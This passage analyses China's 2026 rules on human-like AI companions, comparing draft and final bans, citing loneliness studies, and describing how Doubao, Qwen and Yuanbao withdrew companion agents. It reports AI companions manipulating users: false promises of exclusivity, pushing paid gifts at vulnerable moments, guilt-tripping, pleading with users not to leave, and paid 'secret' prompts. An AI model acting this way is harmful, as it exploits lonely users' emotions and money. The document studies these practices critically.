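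Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which helps but can't account for what happened to them during the month. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused the slight falls in average loneliness and socialising over the four weeks.

Longer studies have tested whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence for both. When people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, and when they felt less socially connected, they later turned to chatbots more. However, the first result relied on a single survey question, and chatbot use did not predict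 a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged with their companions spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, along with well-being and current chatbot use, so the same pattern would appear if users' friends had moved away in the meantime. The estimated loss of well-being through reduced contact was also tiny, and 63% of participants had dropped out.

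A trial that randomly assigned people to light or heavy use could settle whether heavy use causes loneliness or results from it, but few ethics committees would approve one that pushed lonely people towards hours of chat a day. A provider that relied on hours of use to detect dependence under Article 11 would flag many people who were lonely before they installed the app, including some the app was helping.

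### Evidence from China

The most widely reported Chinese figure comes from a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI and that more than 20% wanted to talk only to AI.

The second number is alarming but hard to interpret. Xinhua doesn't explain how the centre chose the children, how it worded the question, or whether the 20% refers to all of them or only to those who had used AI. A teenager who agrees with such a statement may have a settled preference or may be reacting to a bad week at school. The survey supports concern about minors, but it doesn't measure dependence or show that AI caused the wish to avoid people.

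A much smaller study, Lai and Cheon's *Fast-food Intimacy* (2026), gives a better idea of what happens in the chats. Its subject is an AI boyfriend on Soul, a Chinese social and dating app. Between January and May 2025, Lai and Cheon interviewed 15 women and one man who had all used it for at least three weeks. They also analysed 56 of the character's public posts, and Lai kept a diary of her own conversations with it.

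The users said the AI companion comforted them. One valued getting an instant reply at two in the morning. Another, whose mother had died by suicide, found it a steady outlet for her grief that her friends and family could not provide. Several liked that they could show their bad moods without being judged.

They also described conduct close to what items 4 to 6 banned. He called women "baby" almost at once and kept claiming to be their husband when they asked him to slow down. When one woman confided in him at a vulnerable moment, he suggested that she buy a virtual ice cream. The app displayed a bar measuring the couple's intimacy and a button that filled it faster for a fee. One user said if she couldn't find someone like him, she might rather not date at all.

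When Lai made a mild sexual joke on Soul, the system withdrew her message and the character told her not to say that. So in 2025, before the draft rules existed, the app already policed sexual content in private chats while it used emotional moments to sell gifts.

Interviews with sixteen volunteers recruited through social media can't show how common these practices are, but they do show that Chinese users had met them before the CAC proposed to ban them. Apps other than Soul use similar sales tactics. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that every app it examined let users begin engaging with a feature before revealing that it cost money.

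### False promises and damage to relationships

None of these studies counted false promises or tested whether they change what users do. The clearest example of such a promise is in Lai's diary. After she saw other women on Soul calling the character their husband and posting their chats with it, the character insisted that she was its only wife. She felt betrayed, even though she was a researcher who knew it was software. This lends some support to the drafters' decision to ban false promises, but one diary can't show that such promises "seriously" affect behaviour, as item 4 required.

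Researchers could fairly easily measure how false promises from AI companions affect users. They could ask companions for promises about memory, availability or exclusivity, check which ones the service keeps, and compare users who received false promises with users who did not.

Damage to relationships is much harder to measure. The 21-day trial found no overall effect on participants' relationships with other people. The year-long Character.AI study measured hours spent with others, and the flattery experiments measured willingness to apologise. All of them relied on users' own reports rather than those of partners or friends, who may notice a change sooner. The measures also don't distinguish harmful losses from beneficial ones. If a woman leaves a violent boyfriend after talking to her AI companion, she spends less time with him and feels less inclined to make amends, and both would count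 as signs of harm.

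## How the bans changed between the draft and the final rules of April 2026

About eleven weeks after the consultation closed, the CAC and four other departments issued a list of bans that differed from the draft's in almost every item. The political part had grown, and the user-protection part no longer named false promises or "emotional traps" but now restricted flattery that makes users dependent. The CAC did not have to explain these changes, so the objections people made publicly are the main clue to why they were made.

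### The dispute over which chatbots to cover

The biggest open question in early 2026 was the scope of the rules. Mayer Brown read the draft as covering AI companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. Singer and Sheehan agreed that the wording could support this broad reading. They pointed to the draft's extra duties for "emotional companionship services", which would have been odd to single out if the rules covered only companions.

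Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC would apply the draft to every chatbot, mainly because of training data. Article 15 of the draft required a user's separate consent before a provider could train a model on that user's conversations, while existing standards let companies use conversations unless the user opted out. Almost all Chinese AI companies rely on such data, so applying Article 15 to every chatbot would have made it harder for them to compete abroad. Singer and Sheehan thought this requirement was especially likely to be softened or removed.

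The CAC softened the consent requirement. Under Article 16 of the final Measures, providers need separate consent only for conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information. This considerably eases the burden on makers of general assistants, but it helps makers of companions much less, because people tell companions about their health, money and faith. 段 and colleagues still warn companies that they may have to change their opt-out systems.

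#### Hong Yanqing's test

Singer and Sheehan thought the CAC might apply the rules to a type of behaviour in any product, rather than to a type of product. Hong Yanqing made a detailed proposal of this kind, a test for "emotional interaction" that required any two of three criteria: active emotion recognition, replies that depend on the results, and an empathetic style.

A system has to recognise an emotion before that emotion can affect its reply, so any system that meets the second criterion also meets the first. In practice, a system meets the test if it recognises emotions and either acts on them or sounds empathetic. A character that sent every user the same loving messages, whatever their mood, would fall outside the rules, though lonely users might still become attached to it.

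A lot would also depend on what "recognition" means. Some companies run a separate program that scores the user's mood, and an engineer can check whether it is switched on. But a language model can detect sadness in the user's words without such a program, so its maker could argue that the product has no emotion recognition.

The test, as Singer and Sheehan describe it, had no minimum duration either, so one gentle reply to someone who mentioned a bad day could have met it. The final Measures, by contrast, require continuous interaction and don't mention emotion recognition. TC260 could still adopt Hong's criteria in a technical standard.

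#### Jeremy Daum's objection

Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected that the human takeover in Article 11 of the draft might make a suicidal crisis worse. According to Singer and Sheehan, Daum worried that another person would suddenly appear in a sensitive conversation the user had thought was private. Some people may confide in a chatbot because no human is listening, and they might stop writing as soon as one joined.

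One argument for requiring a human to take over is that a trained person can ask questions, judge how urgent the danger is and call an ambulance, while a language model may do any of these badly. But a provider would need enough trained staff at all hours, and Singer and Sheehan called the requirement logistically complicated.

### The new crisis duty

The final Measures dropped the compulsory takeover. Article 13 sets two levels of response:

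- If a provider finds that a user is in an extreme emotional state, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help.
- If a user clearly shows a danger to life or health, such as an attempt at suicide, or faces or has suffered a major loss of property, the provider must intervene with appropriate help. It must also promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

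A provider may still choose to have a person talk to the user, but it no longer has to. This only partly addresses Daum's objection, because the provider must still notify someone the user knows. The draft required only minors and elderly people to name such a contact when they registered. Article 12 of the final text requires providers to ask users in general for their age, a guardian or emergency contact, and other necessary information.

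Adding property losses also widened the duty to contact others. If a man confides that he has lost the family's savings on shares, the company might call his wife. Such a call could be dangerous for someone whose emergency contact is a violent partner. Article 13 requires providers to protect privacy while they identify risks, but it has no exception for such cases.

The duty to monitor users became less explicit. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their degree of dependence, while the final text requires them to identify the safety risks that users face. Providers will probably still analyse emotions, because they can hardly detect an extreme emotional state otherwise. The required response to dependence also became weaker. The draft required providers to intervene when they found that a user was addicted, but Article 18 of the final Measures requires only a pop-up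 or similar reminder that the content comes from an AI.

### A narrower scope

Article 2 of the final Measures covers services that simulate a natural person's personality, thinking patterns and communication style to provide continuous emotional interaction, such as emotional care, companionship and support. 段 and colleagues treat the word "continuous" as what separates long-term companionship from a single customer-service chat.

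The Measures do not specify how long an interaction must last to be continuous, so the term might mean one long evening or several months. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said in an interview that long-term memory and a fixed character can create continuous emotional interaction and make users feel that they are talking to a real person (崔爽, 2026, *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*). The custom agents withdrawn from the chatbots Doubao and Qwen on the day the rules took effect had both features.

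Article 2 also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where they "do not involve continuous emotional interaction". The exclusions therefore mostly give examples of services that the definition already leaves out. An AI maths tutor that explains fractions is not covered, but it may well be if it remembers that a pupil's parents are divorcing and asks about it every evening.

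This leaves some doubt about whether the Measures cover general-purpose chatbots. Most people ask them for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, but a few confide in them every night. The Measures apply to services rather than to individual conversations, and they set no threshold for how many users must treat an assistant as a friend before its maker has to comply.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules apply to services offered from abroad. 贾 and 龙 thought the draft could apply to them. Latham & Watkins thinks the final Measures are unlikely to, because, unlike the 2023 generative AI measures, they don't mention foreign providers. The wording on services offered to the public within mainland China is the same in both versions, so the redrafting doesn't explain the disagreement.

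### The two lists compared

郭倩 (2026) reproduced most of the new list in Chinese in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* on the day the list took effect. The table compares that list with Article 7 of the CAC's draft.

| Subject | Draft, Article 7 | Final Measures, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Providing and using the service | Providing the service |
| The state | Item 1: national security, honour and interests | Item 1: the same, plus subversion, overthrow of the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, extremism and "historical nihilism" |
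| Core socialist values | No ban | Item 1: content that violates them |
| Ethnic relations | Item 1: undermining ethnic unity | Item 1: promoting ethnic hatred or discrimination |
| Other social groups | No ban | Item 1: inciting antagonism between groups |
| Religion | Item 1: illegal religious activities | Item 1: the same |
| Rumours | Item 1: rumours that disrupt economic and social order | Item 1: spreading rumours |
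| Vice, violence and crime | Item 2: obscenity, gambling, violence, incitement to crime | Item 1: the same, with pornography named |
| Other people | Item 3: insult, defamation, harm to lawful rights | Item 1: the same |
| Self-harm and verbal violence | Item 5: damaging the user through them | Item 2: generating such content |
| Secrets and personal data | Item 7: "secret-related sensitive information" | Item 3: state, work and trade secrets, privacy and personal information |
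| Harm to minors | No separate ban | Item 4: content that may harm their physical or mental health |
| False promises | Item 4: those that seriously affect users' behaviour | No separate ban |
| Relationships | Item 4: services that damage social relationships | Item 5: excessive catering, inducing dependence or addiction, damaging users' real relationships |
| Emotional manipulation | Item 5: where it damages dignity and mental health | Item 6: where it leads to unreasonable decisions and harms users' rights |
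| Other ways of distorting decisions | Item 6: algorithmic manipulation, misleading information, "emotional traps" | Item 6: "other means" |
| Anything else illegal | Item 8 | Item 7 |

The new list no longer covers "using" a service or "disseminating" content. A user who privately asks for an obscene story therefore doesn't break Article 8, although the 2023 measures still apply to users of generative AI.

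Article 23 of the draft covered *users* who posed a major safety hazard, but the corresponding Article 24 of the final text applies to *services* that pose a major safety risk. The provider must restrict functions or stop the service, and keep records, but Article 24 no longer requires it to report anyone. Providers must still act against illegal use and report it under the 2023 measures.

Item 3 settles what "secret-related sensitive information" meant, in favour of the wider reading. It protects ordinary personal information as well as secrets.

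### The longer political list

The final list merged the draft's first three items into one and added several subjects. Most of the additions changed little for companies, because most AI companions run on generative models and the 2023 measures already banned generative AI from inciting subversion or separatism and from promoting terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred. Two of the additions, historical nihilism and group antagonism, are not on the 2023 list.

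#### Historical nihilism

The Communist Party uses "historical nihilism" for accounts of the past that deny or belittle its own version of history, especially the revolution, its leaders and its heroes. Document No. 9, an internal Party directive from 2013, listed it as one of seven dangerous ideological trends. In 2021, before the Party's centenary, the CAC's reporting centre opened a hotline for people to report examples online.

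The term has no clear legal definition, but a 2016 court case gives some idea of how broadly it can be applied. The historian Hong Zhenkuai had published articles questioning details of a famous wartime story in which five soldiers jumped from a mountain to avoid capture by the Japanese. He asked, for example, whether some of them had slipped. A Beijing court ordered him to apologise for damaging the soldiers' reputation and honour.

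Not all criticism of the past counts as historical nihilism. The Party itself condemned the Cultural Revolution in a 1981 resolution, so a companion that does the same should be safe. The rules are less clear on how a companion should respond when a user wants to write an alternative history in which the Nationalists won the civil war, because item 1 has no exception for fiction. A companion also can't refuse every historical question, since TC260's test limits how often a model may refuse questions about China's history and heroes.

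#### Antagonism, ethnic relations and rumours

The phrase "inciting antagonism between groups" is equally loose. The CAC had used similar language in a campaign that began in September 2025 against accounts that stirred up hostility over people's identity, home region or sex. Suppose a woman complains that her boyfriend forgot her birthday, and her AI companion replies that men are all the same. One remark to one person hardly incites anything, but a cautious provider might filter it out.

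The final text narrowed the ban on "undermining ethnic unity" to a ban on promoting ethnic hatred or discrimination. An AI companion's criticism of government policy towards minorities could still fall under the bans on separatism or harming the national interest.

The final rules widened the ban on rumours. The draft covered only rumours that disrupted economic and social order, a condition that appears in neither the full translation of the final rules by City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, nor the summary by Latham & Watkins. The companion that wrongly told one user that a local bank was failing probably didn't breach the draft. Under the final text, its provider would have to argue that telling one person something is not "spreading" it.

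### Core socialist values become a ban

Article 6 of the draft mentioned the core socialist values only as something to encourage. The final Article 6 omits them, and item 1 of Article 8 instead bans content that violates them. A provider can now face a penalty if its character tells a user something that violates those values.

Under Article 11, training data must still comply with the values. It must also have lawful sources and comply with the law, but it no longer has to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". In both versions, the security assessment covers training data but does not expressly cover compliance with the list of bans.

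On paper, a ban on violating core socialist values demands less than the 2023 duty to uphold them, since neutral content such as a dumpling recipe does neither. But the values include dedication to one's work. A tired user might tell his AI companion that he wants to quit his job and "lie flat", a popular phrase for opting out of the pressure to compete, and the companion might agree that careers are pointless. TC260's tests would probably not count this as a violation, because they measure violations through content such as subversion, terrorism and obscenity, but those tests don't bind an official who applies Article 8.

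### How the user-protection bans changed

#### False promises

The final list does not ban false promises. A provider may still break consumer law if its character makes false claims about what a paid subscription includes. An official could also treat such claims as one of the "other means" in item 6 if they led the user to make a harmful decision.

Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 法治日报 in July 2026 that companies must not advertise companion robots as a replacement for family love or a cure for loneliness, because such claims can't be proven or are likely to mislead. Zhang was discussing advertisements, but the researcher who kept a diary on Soul was upset by a promise from the character itself, that she was its only wife.

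#### Emotional manipulation and bad decisions

The final rules also no longer ban "emotional traps", algorithmic manipulation or misleading information by name. Item 6 names only emotional manipulation. City-Yuwa translates the term as "psychological manipulation", but the Chinese, *qinggan caozong*, refers to emotions.

The draft banned emotional manipulation as part of its ban on damaging users' dignity and mental health. The final text bans it when it leads users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests, which leaves out manipulation that harms users in other ways. For example, an AI companion might make a man feel guilty every time he sees his friends. He goes anyway and spends no money, but he is miserable. The draft would have covered this if the damage was serious enough. Item 6 of the final text doesn't, because he has made no unreasonable decision.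 Item 2 still bans content "such as" verbal violence that damages mental health, but a message like "have fun without me" isn't obviously violent.

Zhang interprets manipulation more concretely, saying that companies should not exploit a user's objective weakness, such as illness or age, to induce unreasonable spending, disposal of property or other decisions against that user's interests. An investigator could apply this test more easily than the word "unreasonable" alone, because illness and age are matters of fact. It is less clear whether loneliness would count as an objective weakness, which matters because lonely people are natural customers for these companies.

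#### Catering to users

The main addition is item 5, which concerns services that excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. 段 and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it, which is that an AI that is always patient and positive may change what people expect of each other and weaken their ability to get along.

The sentence is ambiguous. In City-Yuwa's translation, the service caters to users, which makes them dependent and so damages their relationships. A regulator would have to prove every step on that reading. The Chinese punctuation suggests instead that catering to users and inducing dependence are separate kinds of conduct, and that either breaks the rule if it damages relationships. One expert 崔爽 interviewed summarised the item without mentioning relationships, and the rule would be even easier to enforce on that reading.

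The choice matters most for the loneliest users. If item 5 requires damage to real relationships, a provider could make someone with no relationships completely dependent without breaching it. Article 10 would be the better rule for that case, because it forbids providers to pursue dependence as a goal. The final text changed "design goal" to "service goal", which makes it a little harder for a company that discovered the dependence after launch and carried on to argue that it was never part of the design.

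Items 5 and 6 are also the only named bans in Article 8 that don't begin with "generating" content. In the newspaper commentary *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, 陈姿含 (2026) sees this as a shift from governing content to governing relationships. Messages that are each lawful can together amount to emotional manipulation, so regulators have to examine how a company has designed the interaction and what the service is for. The rest of the list moved toward governing content, since the self-harm ban now applies to content and no longer depends on proof that a user came to harm.

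For the man who said goodnight to his companion, the most useful change is in Article 19, outside the list of bans. It now forbids providers from obstructing a user's exit by continuing the interaction, so the companion's plea to stay is probably a breach if "goodnight" counts as a request to leave. His 30-yuan purchase still looks too small for item 6, and item 5 becomes relevant only if he stops ringing his sister after many such nights.

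### Children and older people

The draft allowed minors to use emotional companionship services if a guardian agreed. Article 14 of the final Measures forbids providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual relative, a virtual partner or another virtual intimate relationship, even with a guardian's consent. Other human-like services need a parent's or guardian's consent if the user is under 14. A 17-year-old therefore can't be offered an AI boyfriend but can use an AI study partner without a guardian's consent. It is less clear whether the ban covers a virtual best friend, because the Measures don't define intimacy.

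The CAC had strong reasons to act to protect children. A CAC official listed possible harm to minors first among the concerns behind the rules (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). But the ban depends on knowing which users are minors. A child can enter a false birthday, and a stricter check would require adults to hand over more personal information.

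Item 4 of Article 8 adds a ban on content for minors that may lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits. Because the ban covers content that "may" have these effects, nobody has to prove that a child was harmed. The wording closely follows the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, but those mainly require a conspicuous warning before such material appears and keep it out of prominent places, while the final Measures prohibit it for AI companions. Read literally, the ban could cover a sad story that makes a teenager cry, so its scope will depend largely on how officials interpret "extreme".

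The final rules dropped the ban in Article 13 of the draft on services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or other people close to them. Article 15 instead requires providers to guide older people towards healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond to requests for help. A widow may now talk to an imitation of her late husband, which might comfort her or help somebody gain access to her savings. The departments may have preferred to deal with this in other rules. 段 and colleagues describe a separate CAC draft on "digital virtual humans", open for comment until May 2026, that would regulate the use of dead people's likenesses.

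### Fines

Article 30 keeps the draft's basic penalty structure. Penalties under other laws still take priority. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities normally start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. They can now also require a provider to suspend new registrations.

If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (up to about US$30,000) if the violation endangers people's lives or health and harm results.

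These are the highest fines the five departments could set without special approval from the State Council. A 2021 State Council notice caps fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation threatens life, health or financial security and has harmful consequences.

The fines are still small for a successful company. AlienChat collected 3.63 million yuan in membership fees, about eighteen times the maximum fine. The fines matter mainly for the user-protection bans, because subversion, obscenity and defamation already carry penalties under other laws. If a companion makes people dependent but doesn't endanger their lives, the fine is capped at 100,000 yuan. A ban on new registrations would probably cost its maker more than that.

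### The critique by 董慧娟 and 汪彬

董慧娟 and 汪彬 welcome the final Measures but find three faults in them. They argue that the Measures fall short of "precise regulation", a term borrowed from finance for rules that match each kind of risk.

#### An unclear definition

They still consider "emotional interaction" too abstract, even with "continuous" added. If the rules cover low-risk tools, companies will bear unnecessary costs and regulators will have less time for dangerous products. They propose four signs of an emotional relationship, not all of which need be present: the interaction continues over many exchanges, adapts to a particular person, extends beyond the task to comfort or companionship, and has a main purpose other than completing a task.

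Their redraft of Article 2 would cover products whose main function *or feature* is to build, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship. It lists AI pets, virtual idols and non-medical emotional support as examples, and would exclude functional tools, research systems that the public can't use, and game characters that keep to the game and avoid subjects such as self-harm.

The list would help companies, especially game studios. But part of the complaint is out of date, because the final Measures already exclude functional tools without continuous emotional interaction. The redraft also might not cover a work assistant that some people confide in, because companionship is neither its main function nor its main feature. Those people can become as dependent as the users of a companion app.

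#### Who counts as a provider

The draft loosely defined "provider", and the final rules dropped the definition. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 object that neither version distinguishes the company that runs a companion app from the company that supplies the underlying model. Article 11 sets duties for pre-training, the first stage of building a model, but many app makers do no pre-training. It is unclear whether a model maker without its own companion app must comply.

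They would make a supplier's liability depend on what it knows and controls. A supplier with no reason to know that its general model is used in a companion would have only general duties, such as lawful training and basic security. If it knew or should have known and took no reasonable steps to limit the use, it would be liable to the extent of its fault. A supplier that knowingly supported an illegal or clearly dangerous service could also be liable, according to its role. They also want suppliers to forbid emotional manipulation in their contracts and to watch for high-risk use.

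This division is sensible in principle, since the app maker usually writes the character's instructions and earns money from long conversations. But monitoring is awkward, because to detect a manipulative companion, a model supplier would have to read private conversations between another company and its users.

#### Age as the only measure of vulnerability

The final Measures give special protection to minors and the elderly. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 argue that this overlooks people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness, who may be easier for a flattering AI companion to harm than a healthy elderly person. Under the Civil Code, legal capacity depends on mental condition as well as age, and the EU's AI Act also recognises disability and social or economic hardship. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 cite an American man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. He was 56 and had a history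 of alcohol abuse, self-harm and mental illness, so a rule based on age would have treated him as an ordinary adult.

The objection is persuasive, but the remedy is less so. Besides psychological tests, they propose that users with such conditions name a contact person, whose consent the provider would need before offering emotional companionship. They also insist that the contact should not act as a barrier to the service, but a contact who refused consent would prevent the user from having the companion.

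## How the rules have been applied since July 2026

Around the time the final Measures took effect, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance removed AI companions from their general-purpose chatbots. The Measures did not require this, and several dedicated companion apps stayed open with new restrictions.

### The withdrawals

All three chatbots had offered "agents", characters with a set identity and personality that users chose from a list or built themselves. Some agents looked things up or wrote documents, while others acted as boyfriends, older sisters or copies of dead relatives. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what happened to the agents from company notices and press reports.

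| Chatbot | End of the feature | Access to old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Hidden once the feature closed, so users had to copy them beforehand |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 10 and 15 July | Ended with the feature, though users could export conversations beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |

Alibaba's notices gave two closure dates for Qwen, the first for human-like and user-made agents and the second for the whole agent service. Yuan and colleagues could not establish whether Alibaba closed the service in two stages or changed its schedule. Doubao's agents went offline shortly after 7 p.m. on 15 July and Qwen's late that night, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026).

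ByteDance had announced the closure on the evening of 3 July, giving Doubao users twelve days' notice. It also said that nobody would be able to view or restore the old data in the app after 15 October. Yuan and colleagues found that ByteDance had recommended Maoxiang, its companion app, for creating new agents, with no guarantee that existing companions or their histories would transfer. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) therefore seems too generous in describing the three months between the closure and the October deadline as a chance for users to move their data to Maoxiang.

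The Measures do little to help users when an app closes. Article 20 requires advance notice of a closure but sets no minimum period, and Article 16 requires an option to copy chat histories but doesn't require a format that another app could read. Twelve days' notice and a folder of screenshots may well have been enough to comply.

### The apps that stayed open

Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao continued to operate. Xingye is the Chinese sister of MiniMax's Talkie, and Zhumengdao is the app that media reports had linked to a ten-year-old's self-harm. Maoxiang blocked some interactions for minors and added reminders that appear after two hours of use. Xingye now asks minors for a guardian's name, identity number and phone number, offers them fewer characters, and locks them out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Zhumengdao requires adults to verify their identity.

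Some smaller apps went further. EVE accepts only adults. MoMood suspended its service on 21 May to make changes, and by mid-July it limited minors to English practice and educational characters that offered emotional guidance, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026).

Beijing Daily's reporters tested dozens of companion characters in the first days and found many gaps in compliance. The label identifying a character as AI was often in small grey-white text that was hard to see against the character's picture. Many characters listed under "romance" were older brothers, guardians or family members. Some mainstream apps still didn't require identity checks, so minors could use them normally. When a reporter rang the number on Xingye's website for reporting harmful content, the line was out of service. Article 21 requires accessible and effective complaint channels, so an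 official could probably have proved a breach by calling the number.

Xingye's sales methods are harder to judge. After a reporter exchanged more than ten messages with a new character, Xingye showed a pop-up saying that the character's files contained new secrets, possibly about the user. Reading them cost 400 "diamonds", or 4 yuan. The offer resembles the "one more thing" reply that kept people talking longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, because both appeal to curiosity without sounding hostile. The offer may not breach the ban on emotional manipulation, since few officials would call a 4-yuan purchase an unreasonable decision that harms the buyer. But Xingye also charged for the character's memos, its livestream and its secret forum account, so a user could spend more than 4 yuan in total.

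MiniMax could lose substantial revenue if regulators object to its apps Xingye and Talkie. The two apps had 1.39 million paying users in the first three quarters of 2025 and brought in US$18.75 million, about 35% of the company's revenue, according to its share prospectus, as reported by Beijing Daily.

Companion apps advertised to people leaving Doubao and Qwen, and users swapped advice on moving a character's personality to a new app and getting around that app's limits. The closures therefore moved at least some emotionally attached users from general assistants to apps that make money from that attachment.

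### Why companies closed features that the Measures allow

The Measures still allow adults to have virtual partners and relatives. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a state institute for the electronics industry, told 崔爽 that the rules set safety limits on custom agents without stopping their development. ByteDance presumably agreed, since it kept companions for adults on Maoxiang. Article 24 requires action against major safety risks, but none of the three companies is known to have reported one.

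ByteDance attributed Doubao's closure to a "product function adjustment", which explains very little. The fuller explanations come from outsiders.

Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the companies feared breaking the rules by accident. She told Southern Metropolis Daily that an agent built as a tool might acquire an emotional memory and gradually become a companion. There were too many agents to check one by one, so the platforms closed the feature as a precaution. Her explanation fits Article 2, because a company launching an agent can't determine whether the interaction will become continuous and emotional, which depends partly on how people use it.

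Tian Feng, who runs a technology research institute, stresses cost. He argues that user-made agents give a large platform unlimited responsibility for reviewing them, and that removing them from the main app is the cheapest way to comply for companies now more interested in paid work tools. Tian also points out that Doubao and Qwen easily exceed the user numbers that trigger a security assessment. This point is weaker, since successful companion apps presumably exceed them too and stayed open. The difference is that companions are the whole business of an app like Xingye but were a sideline for Doubao.

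Analysts quoted by 程靓 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？新规为AI情感陪伴戴紧箍，豆包、千问切割*, similarly describe the closures as a way to isolate risk without abandoning agents altogether. Some users suspected that ByteDance wanted to push them from a free feature towards products it could charge for. ByteDance's recommendation of Maoxiang is consistent with this motive, but also with only wanting to keep risky characters away from its main app.

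The Associated Press's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) states as fact that the companies acted to comply with the new restrictions. The timing makes it very likely that the Measures played a part, especially as two of the companies chose to act on the day the rules took effect. Without the companies' internal documents, any estimate of how much the Measures mattered compared with cost and strategy is a guess.

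### What users said on RedNote

Yuan and colleagues also studied how people reacted on RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social network popular with young city dwellers. They searched for posts from 10 April to 10 August 2026 using 55 pairs of terms, such as "AI agent removal" with "AI lover". After cleaning the data, they had 4,035 posts with images. A language model screened these and kept 1,556 as relevant. It classified 94.5% correctly in a sample of 200 posts that two researchers had labelled by hand.

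The team then drew 120 posts at random from before, during and after the closures, with quotas for a mix of lengths and comment activity. When the researchers collected the discussions, 89 of these posts were still online, with 1,425 usable comments and 2,005 replies. People read and coded the material from then on. To protect privacy, the study paraphrases everything users wrote.

#### Loss

Many users tried to move their companions to another app by copying over character descriptions, chat logs, pictures and voice recordings. Some felt that it had worked. Others found that the companion had the right name but seemed like a stranger, because its replies showed no trace of their history together or described events that had never happened. One user said that moving the companion had felt like losing a lover for a second time.

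A few people kept their original accounts in case ByteDance or Alibaba reopened the feature. Others discussed rebuilding the companion on their own computers, which would protect it from another closure but takes equipment and skill. One person who received this advice didn't own a computer. Volunteers shared export tools and instructions, and sometimes helped strangers sort their chat histories.

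#### Responsibility

Users disagreed about whom to blame. Some blamed the regulators, and compared the platforms to exam candidates who are given too little time and then blamed for failing. Others blamed the companies. One user argued in a post that if the rules had forced Doubao's closure, more permissive companion apps should have faced restrictions too. The user suspected ByteDance of steering people to Maoxiang and urged them not to go. A commenter objected that the comparison was unfair because Maoxiang had different safeguards and was designed for role-play.

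The post is correct that the Measures allowed AI companions, but this doesn't show that ByteDance was motivated by money. The effort of checking so many user-made agents could also explain its choice.

The argument also divided users. Some described people who moved to Maoxiang as traitors, and others urged Doubao users to give Maoxiang bad reviews to pressure ByteDance. Maoxiang users replied that this would hurt people who were just as attached to their own companions and had nothing to do with the closure.

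#### Proportionality

Users commonly complained that the restrictions made no distinction between adults and children, or between casual users and people with years of shared history. Some argued that people turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, so taking it away leaves them with even less. Not all users objected to regulation. One would have accepted identity checks or a reasonable charge to keep an established companion. Others proposed stronger protection for minors, reminders about time, longer notice and read-only access to old chats.

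The Measures already provide for reminders and extra protection for minors, so these users partly wanted the Measures applied as written, without the closures.

#### Limits of the study

Eighty-nine posts can show the range of reactions but not how common each one was. People who felt a loss had more reason to post than people who deleted the app without regret. The search terms probably added to this bias, since they included "AI agent revival" and "opposition to AI-agent removal" but nothing that someone relieved by the closures would be likely to write. Commenters may never have had a companion themselves. Of the 34 posts sampled from after the closures, 14 had disappeared by the time of collection, so the study has the least evidence on how people adapted.

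The study by Yuan and colleagues also can't establish why the companies acted, because they had only users' interpretations and public notices. They warn that the closeness in time between a closure and the Measures doesn't establish that the Measures caused it.

### Users in the press

Li Linlin, 24, told the Associated Press that she had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She said she lost him without getting to say goodbye and cried for days.

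China News Weekly's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) reports interviews with four users. Cheng Lu had spent a year and a half talking to a character from a television drama, after people around her dismissed her troubles as self-indulgent. Wu Han had created a "gentle older sister" character in 2024. In April 2026 the character became colder and began refusing hugs, saying Wu was too young. Wu took this as a sign that the company was already adjusting it.

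Yang Shuming's boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She cloned his voice on an agent and gave it his personality, his life story and their memories. Four days after she finished, she received notice of the closure and felt that she had lost him again.

A regulator could read Li's grief as evidence of the emotional dependence the Measures are meant to prevent. It is also evidence that ending a companion abruptly causes distress, and Article 10 makes providers responsible for safety both while they run a service and when they shut it down. Yang's case does not fit the dependence reading well, because she had used the agent for only a few days and was grieving for a person.

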